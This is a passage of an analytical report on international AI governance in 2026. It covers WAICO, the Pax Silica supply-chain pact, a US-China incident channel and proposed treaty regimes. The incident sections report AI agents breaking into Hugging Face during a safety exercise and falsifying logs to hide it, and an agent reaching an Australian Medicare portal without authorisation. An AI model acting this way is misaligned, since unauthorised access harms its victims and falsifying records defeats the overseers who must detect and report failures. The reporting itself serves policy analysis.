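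None of these accounts mentions a duty to report on developers, share test results or admit inspectors. A body that works on standards could later agree on common methods for testing dangerous abilities, which would take it to the third level. But China, which founded the organisation and will host it, is the only member with a large frontier industry, so a disclosure duty would fall almost entirely on China.

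China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first to ratify, which its foreign ministry presented as proof of sincerity, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The Russian government's acceptance took effect on 26 November. Quick ratification shows that China wants the organisation to succeed, but it is poor evidence that China would ratify an agreement with inspections, since this one does not appear to require it to disclose any secrets.

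### The American supply-chain pact

The United States has also built a coalition, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI depends on. Some of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The official list has ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported nine. American officials expected the European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

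The participants want to protect "sensitive technologies", which the text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) defines as goods, software and knowledge that would give a hostile state a military advantage or economic leverage. They also want to protect "critical infrastructure", which includes the ports, power supplies and digital networks behind AI supply chains. They agreed to set up working groups and have proposed five, which would cover subjects such as AI adoption, supply chains and security.

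The declaration does not require participants to disclose anything. They reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their policies on sensitive technology. That could lead them to share information about Chinese buyers and smugglers, as partners in the American chip controls might want to do, but Japan and India would not learn from it what an American developer is building. The declaration also lists unauthorised exposure of data among the dangers to infrastructure. Its signatories are cooperating to keep information from a rival, which is nearly the opposite of reciprocal oversight.

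### Whether anyone has to disclose anything

The table shows where each power stood in early December 2026.

| Body or agreement | United States | China | European Union | Britain | What a member government must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network | Member | Outside | Member | Member and coordinator | Nothing; joint tests are voluntary |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | In the G7 | Outside the G7 | Takes part in the G7 | In the G7 | Nothing; companies choose to report |
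| Council of Europe convention | Signed | Not signed | Signed | Signed | Its steps to carry out the convention, once in force |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Voted against the panel's members | Voted in favour | No member state voted against | Did not vote against | Nothing |
| WAICO | Outside | Founder; has ratified | Outside | Outside | No known duty concerning developers |
| San Francisco Declaration | Signed | Outside | Expected to sign in November | Signed | Nothing |

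Suppose an American developer finds that one of its unreleased models can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The developer may tell the American institute, which may tell the British one, but members of the institutes' network do not have to share such findings. If the developer reports through the OECD, it can describe its testing in general terms some months later. The Council of Europe convention would probably not apply, because the model is still in research. The UN's scientists would learn of the finding when the public did. If the developer were Chinese, China would have no known duty to tell any of the other 37 founders of WAICO.

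The EU AI Act comes closest to an exception. It requires a French developer such as Mistral to give its documentation to the Commission on request, and the French government cannot veto that. But the duty falls on the company, and the EU does not have to disclose anything to outsiders in return.

International AI initiatives almost always exclude military matters. The UN bodies, WAICO, the Council of Europe convention and the World Internet Conference study of 24 countries all do so in some form. Governments seem to have accepted this exclusion easily, even though they agreed on little else. But frontier models are general-purpose, and a company can sell the same one to a bank and an air force. A government that wanted to avoid disclosing a model could probably cite its military use.

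### How Washington came to reject "globalist" regulation

The United States was once among the main sponsors of international work on AI. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, it joined China, the EU and more than 20 other governments in declaring that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In March 2024 it wrote the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. It signed the Council of Europe's AI convention that September and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes two months later.

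The Trump administration changed course at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. In September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

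Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

The United States has changed its attitude much more than it has changed what it discloses. The Biden administration never accepted a duty to show other governments what American developers were doing. It signed voluntary texts and a treaty with a security exemption, and it offered access through companies that had agreed to it. The Trump administration still signs some voluntary texts. In February 2026, the month it voted against the UN panel, it joined China and more than 80 other governments in the declaration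 of the New Delhi AI summit.

The best argument for the American position is that equal disclosure rules would mainly reveal American secrets. At the UN, each of 193 governments has one vote, and most of them have no frontier developers, so they could write rules that would burden only other countries. Some might favour a rule because it would slow the leader down.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who created Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that the G7 and G20 were not equipped to build networks that support AI innovation (XYZ.pl, *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*). He wants Pax Silica to offer an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, whose emphasis on "digital sovereignty" he thinks could push countries into wasteful duplication. In June 2026, 35 signatories backed a related American declaration that promotes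 "innovation-friendly" regulation (ABC Color, *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece*, 2026).

The United States also has other ways to study Chinese models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of several DeepSeek models, which it could run without Chinese officials' approval because DeepSeek releases its weights. It found that agents based on one of the models were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on American frontier models.

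These arguments are strong against a global regulator run by majority vote, but weaker against a small agreement that requires the United States and China to give each other the same reports, since neither could be outvoted. The United States has also agreed to an incident channel with China. Testing published models reveals nothing about the models a Chinese developer keeps private, and Chinese companies could stop publishing their best work. Trump's speech is therefore good evidence that he would reject a body with power over American companies, but only moderate evidence about whether he would reject a two-way exchange he had negotiated himself.

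### Why China prefers bodies built around the UN

China has supported UN work on AI since Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2024, it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills, which the United States co-sponsored. China also signed the declarations at the Bletchley and Paris AI summits.

WAICO's best argument is that AI affects everyone, while a few rich countries make most of the rules. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Many of these governments care more about access to AI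 than about inspecting it. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, mainly for developing countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

The approach serves China's interests too. The G7 and the institute network exclude China, but developing countries can give it a majority in the General Assembly. China opposes American restrictions on chips, and a forum concerned with fair access to technology is a good place to say so. In the talks on biological weapons, it similarly sought an end to export controls it considered discriminatory. Russia has a comparable interest, and its deputy prime minister said that membership of WAICO would help promote Russian AI abroad.

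WAICO doesn't fully fit the UN-centred policy. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) stresses that the organisation will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is independent, and China hosts its headquarters and holds the treaty documents. China may have wanted a body that could start work without American consent.

These forums currently require little of China, which a sceptic would say is why China likes them, but the bodies that the United States prefers also require little of their members. Where China had a choice, it prioritised training and technical standards, and it has not publicly offered to open its developers' unreleased models to other members. Its willingness to disclose is therefore largely untested.

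### Europe and Britain

The European Union takes part in most of the same bodies as the United States. It belongs to the institute network, takes part in the G7 process and has signed the Council of Europe convention. It has good reason to favour disclosure because it has few frontier developers and would learn far more from an exchange than it gave away. It also wants other countries to adopt compatible rules, so that European companies face fewer competitors working under looser ones.

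The EU's dependence on American technology, however, gives it a reason to align with the United States. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the member states refused to let the Commission open talks on joining Pax Silica, while the EU was considering how much it relied on American suppliers. Helberg was also attacking the EU AI Act and similar laws as "innovation killers". But the Commission joined in June, as CNA's *EU joins US-led 'Pax Silica' on securing AI, chip supply chains* reports, and Germany and the Netherlands joined the same week. Joining did not require the EU to give up the AI Act, but it tied the EU more closely to a coalition whose leader opposes such laws.

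Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and set up a government institute to test frontier models, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It refused to sign the Paris statement that month, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The government denied that it was following Washington, and its objection that the statement was too weak on security was nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint about excessive regulation.

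Britain's influence depends heavily on its institute, which needs access to unreleased American models. No treaty guarantees that access, and a dispute with the US government or with two or three companies could end it. Britain therefore has more reason than most countries to keep joint testing voluntary and friendly. A binding regime would make its access more secure, but Britain would have to persuade the United States to accept one.

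## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. If the channel works, each country will disclose failures in its own AI systems to the other, which no international AI body currently requires. By early December neither government had published any rules for the channel.

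### From Geneva to the White House

Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported that the two presidents agreed to start government talks on AI at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both sides called the meeting "constructive", according to *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024). But the meeting produced no concrete agreement, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares it to "setting up the table". Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that the governments later agreed to arrange a second round, but no such round is known to have taken place before Biden left office.

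The most specific result of that period was a statement by Biden and Xi in Peru in November 2024, which affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It did not require either side to disclose anything, and neither offered a way to verify compliance. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, which carries an AFP report, notes that little further cooperation followed.

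President Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. By then Anthropic had withheld its model Mythos from public release, fearing hackers would exploit it, which gave both governments reason to worry about criminals as well as each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes him describing it as best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. A few days later China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed on a government dialogue. Its remarks in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) don't mention a protocol.

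Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China signed up 28 partner countries in Shanghai. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, since the two leaders had agreed to the talks in May, two months before the Shanghai signing.

US and Chinese trade negotiators worked out the details. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* relays a Chinese commerce ministry statement that the two teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. They agreed that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, would also set up the AI dialogue, and the two men held a first session. Xi then made a state visit to Washington.

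Putting AI under the trade talks helps because Bessent and He meet often and can take a problem straight to their presidents. But neither is a technical official, and a tariff dispute could interrupt their contact. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the two countries had extended their trade truce by only two months beyond its expiry on 10 November.

### Two texts from one summit

Each government published its own list of what the September summit had achieved. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the White House version, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version in English. The passages on AI are so similar that the two sides almost certainly negotiated them together, though some differences remain.

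| Subject | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
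| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'" | No corresponding sentence |

Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which supports the commerce ministry's claim that a first one had already taken place. However, Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as the first.

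The terminology could matter more. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. By that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" might not cover any system that exists today. The White House evidently means AI in general, so the two governments can talk without agreeing on a definition, but a written protocol would need one. China has not adopted the American term. Its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reports.

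The Chinese text also includes a promise of a memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication. That would be a separate arrangement, so an AI failure at a military laboratory might fall under one channel, both, or neither.

### What Bessent and Trump added in November

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgement. He also said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). One aim was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". In September he had said that protocols might cover autonomous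 agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

A working alert system would reach incident notification, the second of the five levels of disclosure. The exchange on testing would reach the third only if officials shared actual test questions and techniques as well as general advice.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. Trump did not say what the guardrails would contain or when officials would negotiate them. Technology outages at home were causing him political trouble at the time, so he may have made the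 announcement partly for American voters.

The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should "always" be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" actions and operations. The narrower version would leave many decisions to software. For example, a general could order an air campaign and let a program choose every target, and a human would still have been involved in launching the operation.

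According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons specified the decision it covered. The 2026 understanding is broader, but it rests on one minister's account in a television interview and has no agreed wording that either government could cite against the other.

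In these reported remarks, neither Trump nor Bessent said whether the dialogue had held the November session both governments had promised. The leaders' next chance to settle anything is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump expects Xi to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The two leaders will also have to deal with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which will leave less time for AI.

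### How a warning would reach the other government

In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments also have not named the staff who would run it or explained whether the recipient of a warning may ask questions and expect answers.

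Governments can warn each other about an incident only after someone detects it. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. VOA reports that the agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For at least those four days, a government that relied on OpenAI for warnings would have had nothing to pass on.

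The developer must then tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States still has no such federal rule, and a Chinese developer might hesitate to report a failure that could embarrass the authorities.

Officials who receive a report have to establish what happened and decide how much to share. Triolo thinks this work would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes. Intelligence agencies would probably also want a say. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese network through an undisclosed software flaw, warning China would prompt it to fix a flaw that American spies might have been using too.

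The officials also need a threshold. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold, since the victim was in the United States, but probably not Chan's. A low threshold lets each side learn about failures before anyone gets hurt. It could also produce so many messages that officials stop reading them closely, and each message would reveal to a rival something about how the sender's systems fail. A high threshold avoids most of these problems, but the channel might go unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked.

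Once an incident meets the threshold, a useful message would identify the system, give the time and place, state whether the developer has stopped the incident, and advise the recipient on how to protect itself. This advice is the most sensitive part. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. American officials would therefore assume that a warning about a software flaw might reach Chinese security agencies before anyone had fixed it. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

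The recipient then has to decide whether to believe the message. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction is essential, but the two can look the same from outside. If 700 agents attacked a Chinese power company from American servers, the US government would call it an accident whether or not it was one. The Chinese government would want logs showing how the agents chose the target, but those logs might reveal how OpenAI trains and tests its models.

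Sisson says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. Officials at a technical office could not spend a week checking such a report, so the channel would need an emergency route with less checking, which would increase the risk of false alarms.

### Where 84 days went in the Medicare case

Discovering an incident and notifying the affected government can take months, even when that government is friendly. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal that held data connected with Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

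When OpenAI made the discovery, between 44 (if it was 1 August) and 74 (if it was 31 August) of those days had already passed. The company then took 10 to 40 days to tell Australia. A diplomatic channel could have shortened only this second period, which was less than half of the total.

If the portal had belonged to a Chinese province, OpenAI had discovered the access on 15 August, and American law had required a report within 72 hours, a federal office would have had the report by 18 August. If officials had then needed three days to check it, Beijing would have received a message on 21 August, 64 days after the access. The channel and the reporting law together would have saved 20 days, while better monitoring at OpenAI could have saved nearly two months.

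Perhaps nobody would have sent the message. An agent that looked at health data and harmed nobody might fall below Chan's threshold. California's reporting law might not have applied either, because it focuses on cases such as deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers to defeat safety controls. Without a federal duty to report, OpenAI's lawyers could have advised it to say nothing, since notifying Beijing would have meant admitting to breaking into a Chinese government system.

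The delay could also have made the channel harmful. If Chinese security officials had noticed the intrusion in July and asked Washington about it, American officials would have replied honestly that they had no record of it, because OpenAI had not yet discovered it. When OpenAI's discovery came to light a month later, Beijing might reasonably have concluded that the Americans had lied, and it would have had less reason to trust the next message.

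The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing that an early reply means only "we are checking". It would help more if developers kept reliable records of what their agents do on the internet and searched those records promptly, which would not require an agreement with China.

### The convention that followed Chernobyl

Governments have previously agreed within months to warn each other of accidents. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after a power station in Sweden had detected the fallout. On 26 September, states meeting at the IAEA in Vienna adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect on 27 October. China ratified it in 1987 and the United States in 1988, so both have already accepted a binding and reciprocal duty to report one kind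 of technological accident.

The duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border in an amount that could matter for another state's safety. The government concerned must notify the states that may be affected and the IAEA "forthwith", directly or through the agency, and give the nature, time and exact location of the accident. It must then share what it knows about the cause, the likely course of events, the weather and the protective measures it plans, and keep this information up to date. If affected states ask for more, it must respond promptly as far as is reasonably practicable. Each member also names a contact point that is available at all hours.

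| Question | 1986 convention | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | Releases that could matter for safety across a border | Undefined beyond "incidents", which Bessent called "serious" |
| Who sends and receives warnings? | Named contact points, available continuously | Unnamed |
| What must a warning contain? | A list of items, starting with nature, time and place | Undefined |
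| What happens next? | Updates, and answers to questions | Undefined |

The convention covers any reactor "wherever located", including those in submarines, but the duty to report does not extend to accidents with nuclear weapons. Article 3 lets states report other accidents voluntarily, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all declared that they would do so for accidents involving their nuclear weapons. Something similar could work for AI, with a firm duty for commercial systems and a voluntary one for military systems. Models that serve both kinds of customer would be difficult to fit into this split. An agent that escapes from a military contractor would also be a danger to others whatever its purpose, as is a submarine reactor that leaks into the sea.

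The convention's record is mixed. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan sent the IAEA regular information, but the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for more information, faster. In April, South Korea complained that Japan had given too little notice before releasing contaminated water into the sea. Japan accepted its duty to notify and had no wish to hide the accident, but its reports were still too slow and not detailed enough.

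Russia's behaviour is more relevant to a rival's incentives. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that an accident had happened there and sent no notification. It could argue that the duty to notify did not apply, because the amounts that reached other countries were too small to be dangerous. The convention lets the state where an accident happens make that judgement first and sets no penalty for judging badly. In August 2019 an explosion during a weapons test on Russia's northern coast killed several nuclear specialists. Although Russia had promised to report weapons accidents voluntarily, it released little information, and what it did release was contradictory.

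Even so, outsiders found out about both Russian incidents, as they had about Chernobyl. Radiation drifts across borders, and anyone with the right instruments can detect it and often trace its source. The Soviet Union could not have concealed Chernobyl for 84 days, and a government that hides a large nuclear accident expects to be caught. An intrusion by an AI agent leaves traces on the victim's computers, but these may not show which company's model the agent used, particularly if it rented servers in a third country or altered the logs.

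A nuclear warning also reveals less that a rival could use. A government that warns Sweden of a reactor fire has to give the place and time, neither of which helps Sweden build a better reactor. Disclosing that a model has learned to defeat a certain kind of security system reveals to a rival that such a model is possible, and perhaps how its developer built it. The 1986 convention is therefore a good guide to what the AI channel's rules should contain, but using it to predict compliance would overestimate how willingly the two governments would follow them.

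### A first step, or the most this relationship will bear

Supporters of the channel claim little progress so far. Sisson told VOA that she expected no breakthrough in November, but that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". Chinese specialists have made a similar case. One, summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and favours narrow work on clearly shared risks, including incident communication and joint exercises. She warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Both governments have a strong interest in avoiding that mistake, whatever their other disagreements.

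Washington and Moscow started with a similar channel and expanded it. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 agreed to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. In 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres for exchanging notifications, which later handled the thousands of messages that New START required. The original hotline carried no inspection data and committed neither side to anything more, but it gave officials on both sides years of practice in sending messages that the other would believe.

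But that process took more than two decades, and the more intrusive disclosure came from separate treaties that depended on a change of Soviet leader. AI developers may release several generations of models in as much time as passed between the hotline and the 1971 agreement.

The sceptical case rests partly on the present rivalry. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. American conduct in November fits his view. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The day after the meeting, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were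 using them. He saw no conflict between this and the agreement on military decisions. A Chinese official might be reluctant to describe Chinese models' failures to the United States, expecting it to use the information to justify more restrictions.

Earlier US-China channels have a worse record than US-Soviet ones. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, US diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. China suspended a joint working group on cybersecurity in 2014 when the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. A year later the two presidents agreed on a cybercrime hotline and regular ministerial talks, but the talks lapsed after 2017. In 2022 China cut off several military contacts over the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's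 defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

In several of these cases China treated communication as a favour it could withdraw to show displeasure, whereas Washington thought contact was most valuable in a crisis. If the AI channel is placed under the trade talks, either side could likewise stop answering over tariffs. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that discussing disputes such as chip exports in separate meetings might help the atmosphere, and the same argument supports separating the channel from the trade talks. A technical office that exchanges a test message every week would be harder to suspend as a show of displeasure than a line between two ministers.

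McGuire is probably right about what the two governments would accept now, but his argument does not show that they would never accept more. He thinks dialogue could help both sides understand the risks and build some confidence. After Chernobyl, states that had never agreed to a general duty to warn adopted one in five months. The AI incidents of 2026 have had a weaker effect. Trump and Xi agreed on talks in May, before the Medicare access and the Hugging Face attack, so neither incident can explain the dialogue. The attack may, however, have helped turn a vague protocol into a specific channel. An accident that seriously harmed people in both countries might lead the two governments to cooperate more, or to cooperate less if each suspected the other of causing it.

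A few easy steps would help show whether either government wants more than an announcement. Each could name a contact point, agree on a one-page form, and run a drill with an invented incident, all without exposing commercial or military secrets. A harder test for the United States is whether Congress or the president requires developers to report incidents to the federal government. For China, it is whether the government ever uses the channel to report a failure that outsiders had not already discovered.

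## Proposed regimes and the case for and against joining

Each government would learn from the incident channel only about failures that the other chose to report. Three published proposals go much further and would open a state's AI industry to outsiders, so each must include some reason for states to join when they could stay out.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries whose AI rules meet a common standard. Belfield, whose paper went online in July 2025, describes an international agency modelled on the IAEA. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, offer the full text of a treaty to halt work on superintelligence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as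 AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

| | Certified countries | International AI agency | Superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that passes a review | US allies, probably without China | The United States and China, then everyone else |
| What members disclose | Their civilian AI rules and how they enforce them | Test results and compliance records; later, entry to the largest data centres | Where nearly all their AI chips are, and the code and data for medium-sized training runs |
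| Inducement | Access to members' markets and chips | Advanced chips, and a share in research and benefits | Chips, and assurance that nobody is building superintelligence |
| Penalty | Bans on trade | Loss of chip imports | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Under the 2023 plan, a new International AI Organization would review a country's rules for civilian AI and certify the country if its regulator enforced them properly. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if AI had gone into making the goods. They could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. This is an early version of conditional market access for AI, and Belfield's agency later applied the same principle to chips.

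Aviation shows how such a system can work. In January 2014 the US aviation regulator downgraded India's safety rating because its Indian counterpart fell short of international standards. Indian airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones. India hired more inspectors and regained its earlier rating in April 2015. The US assessment covered India's regulator, and no airline had to hand over its engineering secrets.

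China would give up fairly little by accepting a review of this kind, because a visitor could study its regulator's work without seeing an unreleased model. For the same reason, the review might miss a laboratory that the government wanted to protect. The plan also covers only civilian AI.

Its weakest assumption about participation is that members would enforce a trade ban against a great power. India wanted more flights to America, but few countries could do without American software or Chinese electronics. As AI spreads through ordinary design and office work, a ban on goods made with it would cover most of what the United States or China exports. The European Union threatened to blacklist the United States over bank-account data, a much milder step than such a ban, but did not carry out the threat.

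### An agency that controls access to chips

Belfield's agency would grow in five phases. National AI institutes would test frontier models, then build ways to share data and results. Governments would use the international AI summits to agree on common safeguards. The agency would then check whether companies and states were keeping to those safeguards, at first by comparing what companies had promised to publish with what they had published. It would try out inspections of data centres only in the last phase.

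A separate Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on states to comply, because its members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Members would begin with a registry of who owns each chip, which Belfield thinks could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

Governments have completed parts of the first two phases through the institutes' network and its joint tests. Belfield expects the later phases to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA took 13 years after its founding to get its model inspection agreement. At that pace, data-centre inspections would begin long after the models that prompted them were retired.

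Belfield thinks the agency would probably leave China out because of general hostility, Chinese anger about chip controls and Western fear of espionage. The threat of withholding chips would not bring in the United States either, because American companies design most of the leading ones. The threat would work best on importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Belfield expects to resent it.

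He also argues that states would join because those with strict rules would not tolerate a "compute haven" that undercut them, much as they object to tax havens. But the United States stayed out of the Common Reporting Standard on bank accounts, and its partners tolerated this. The plan's weakest assumption is that the United States would submit to an agency when the United States itself controls the agency's main penalty.

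### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The 2025 draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek used about three times the proposed limit to train its V3 model, so the ban would stop frontier training in both the United States and China. A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Companies could keep using models they already had.

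Within 120 days, members would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared site and register it with a new technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would also ban research that makes AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> today.

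The United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to check compliance, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. This suits two governments that distrust each other and would not rely on an international staff.

The draft's challenge inspections are weak because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. Any member could request an inspection, and the accused state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China. The clause is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the accused state no vote. Using the veto would make a government look guilty, but it would also give it time to hide evidence.

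Members would not normally sell chips to a state outside the treaty. If that state, or a member, tried to build superintelligence, other members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. Under the treaty, members would promise not to retaliate, but neither nuclear power seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory.

All this depends on both governments coming to believe that superintelligence would probably kill their own people along with everyone else. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain by staying out and winning the race, while one that doubted it would see mainly the drawbacks of joining. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, industry would lose money and inspections could leak secrets. They also accept that the political will does not exist,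 and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Checking a computing limit without seeing the model

A government might accept a limit more readily if it could prove compliance without handing over a model. Suppose that Northland and Southland adopt the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and that a company in Southland has a data centre with 2,000 H100 chips. In a 30-day month, the chips provide 1.44 million chip-hours (2,000 × 720). A forbidden run would take roughly 700,000 chip-hours at about 40% of the chips' top speed, which is ordinary for training, so the company could easily complete one within the month.

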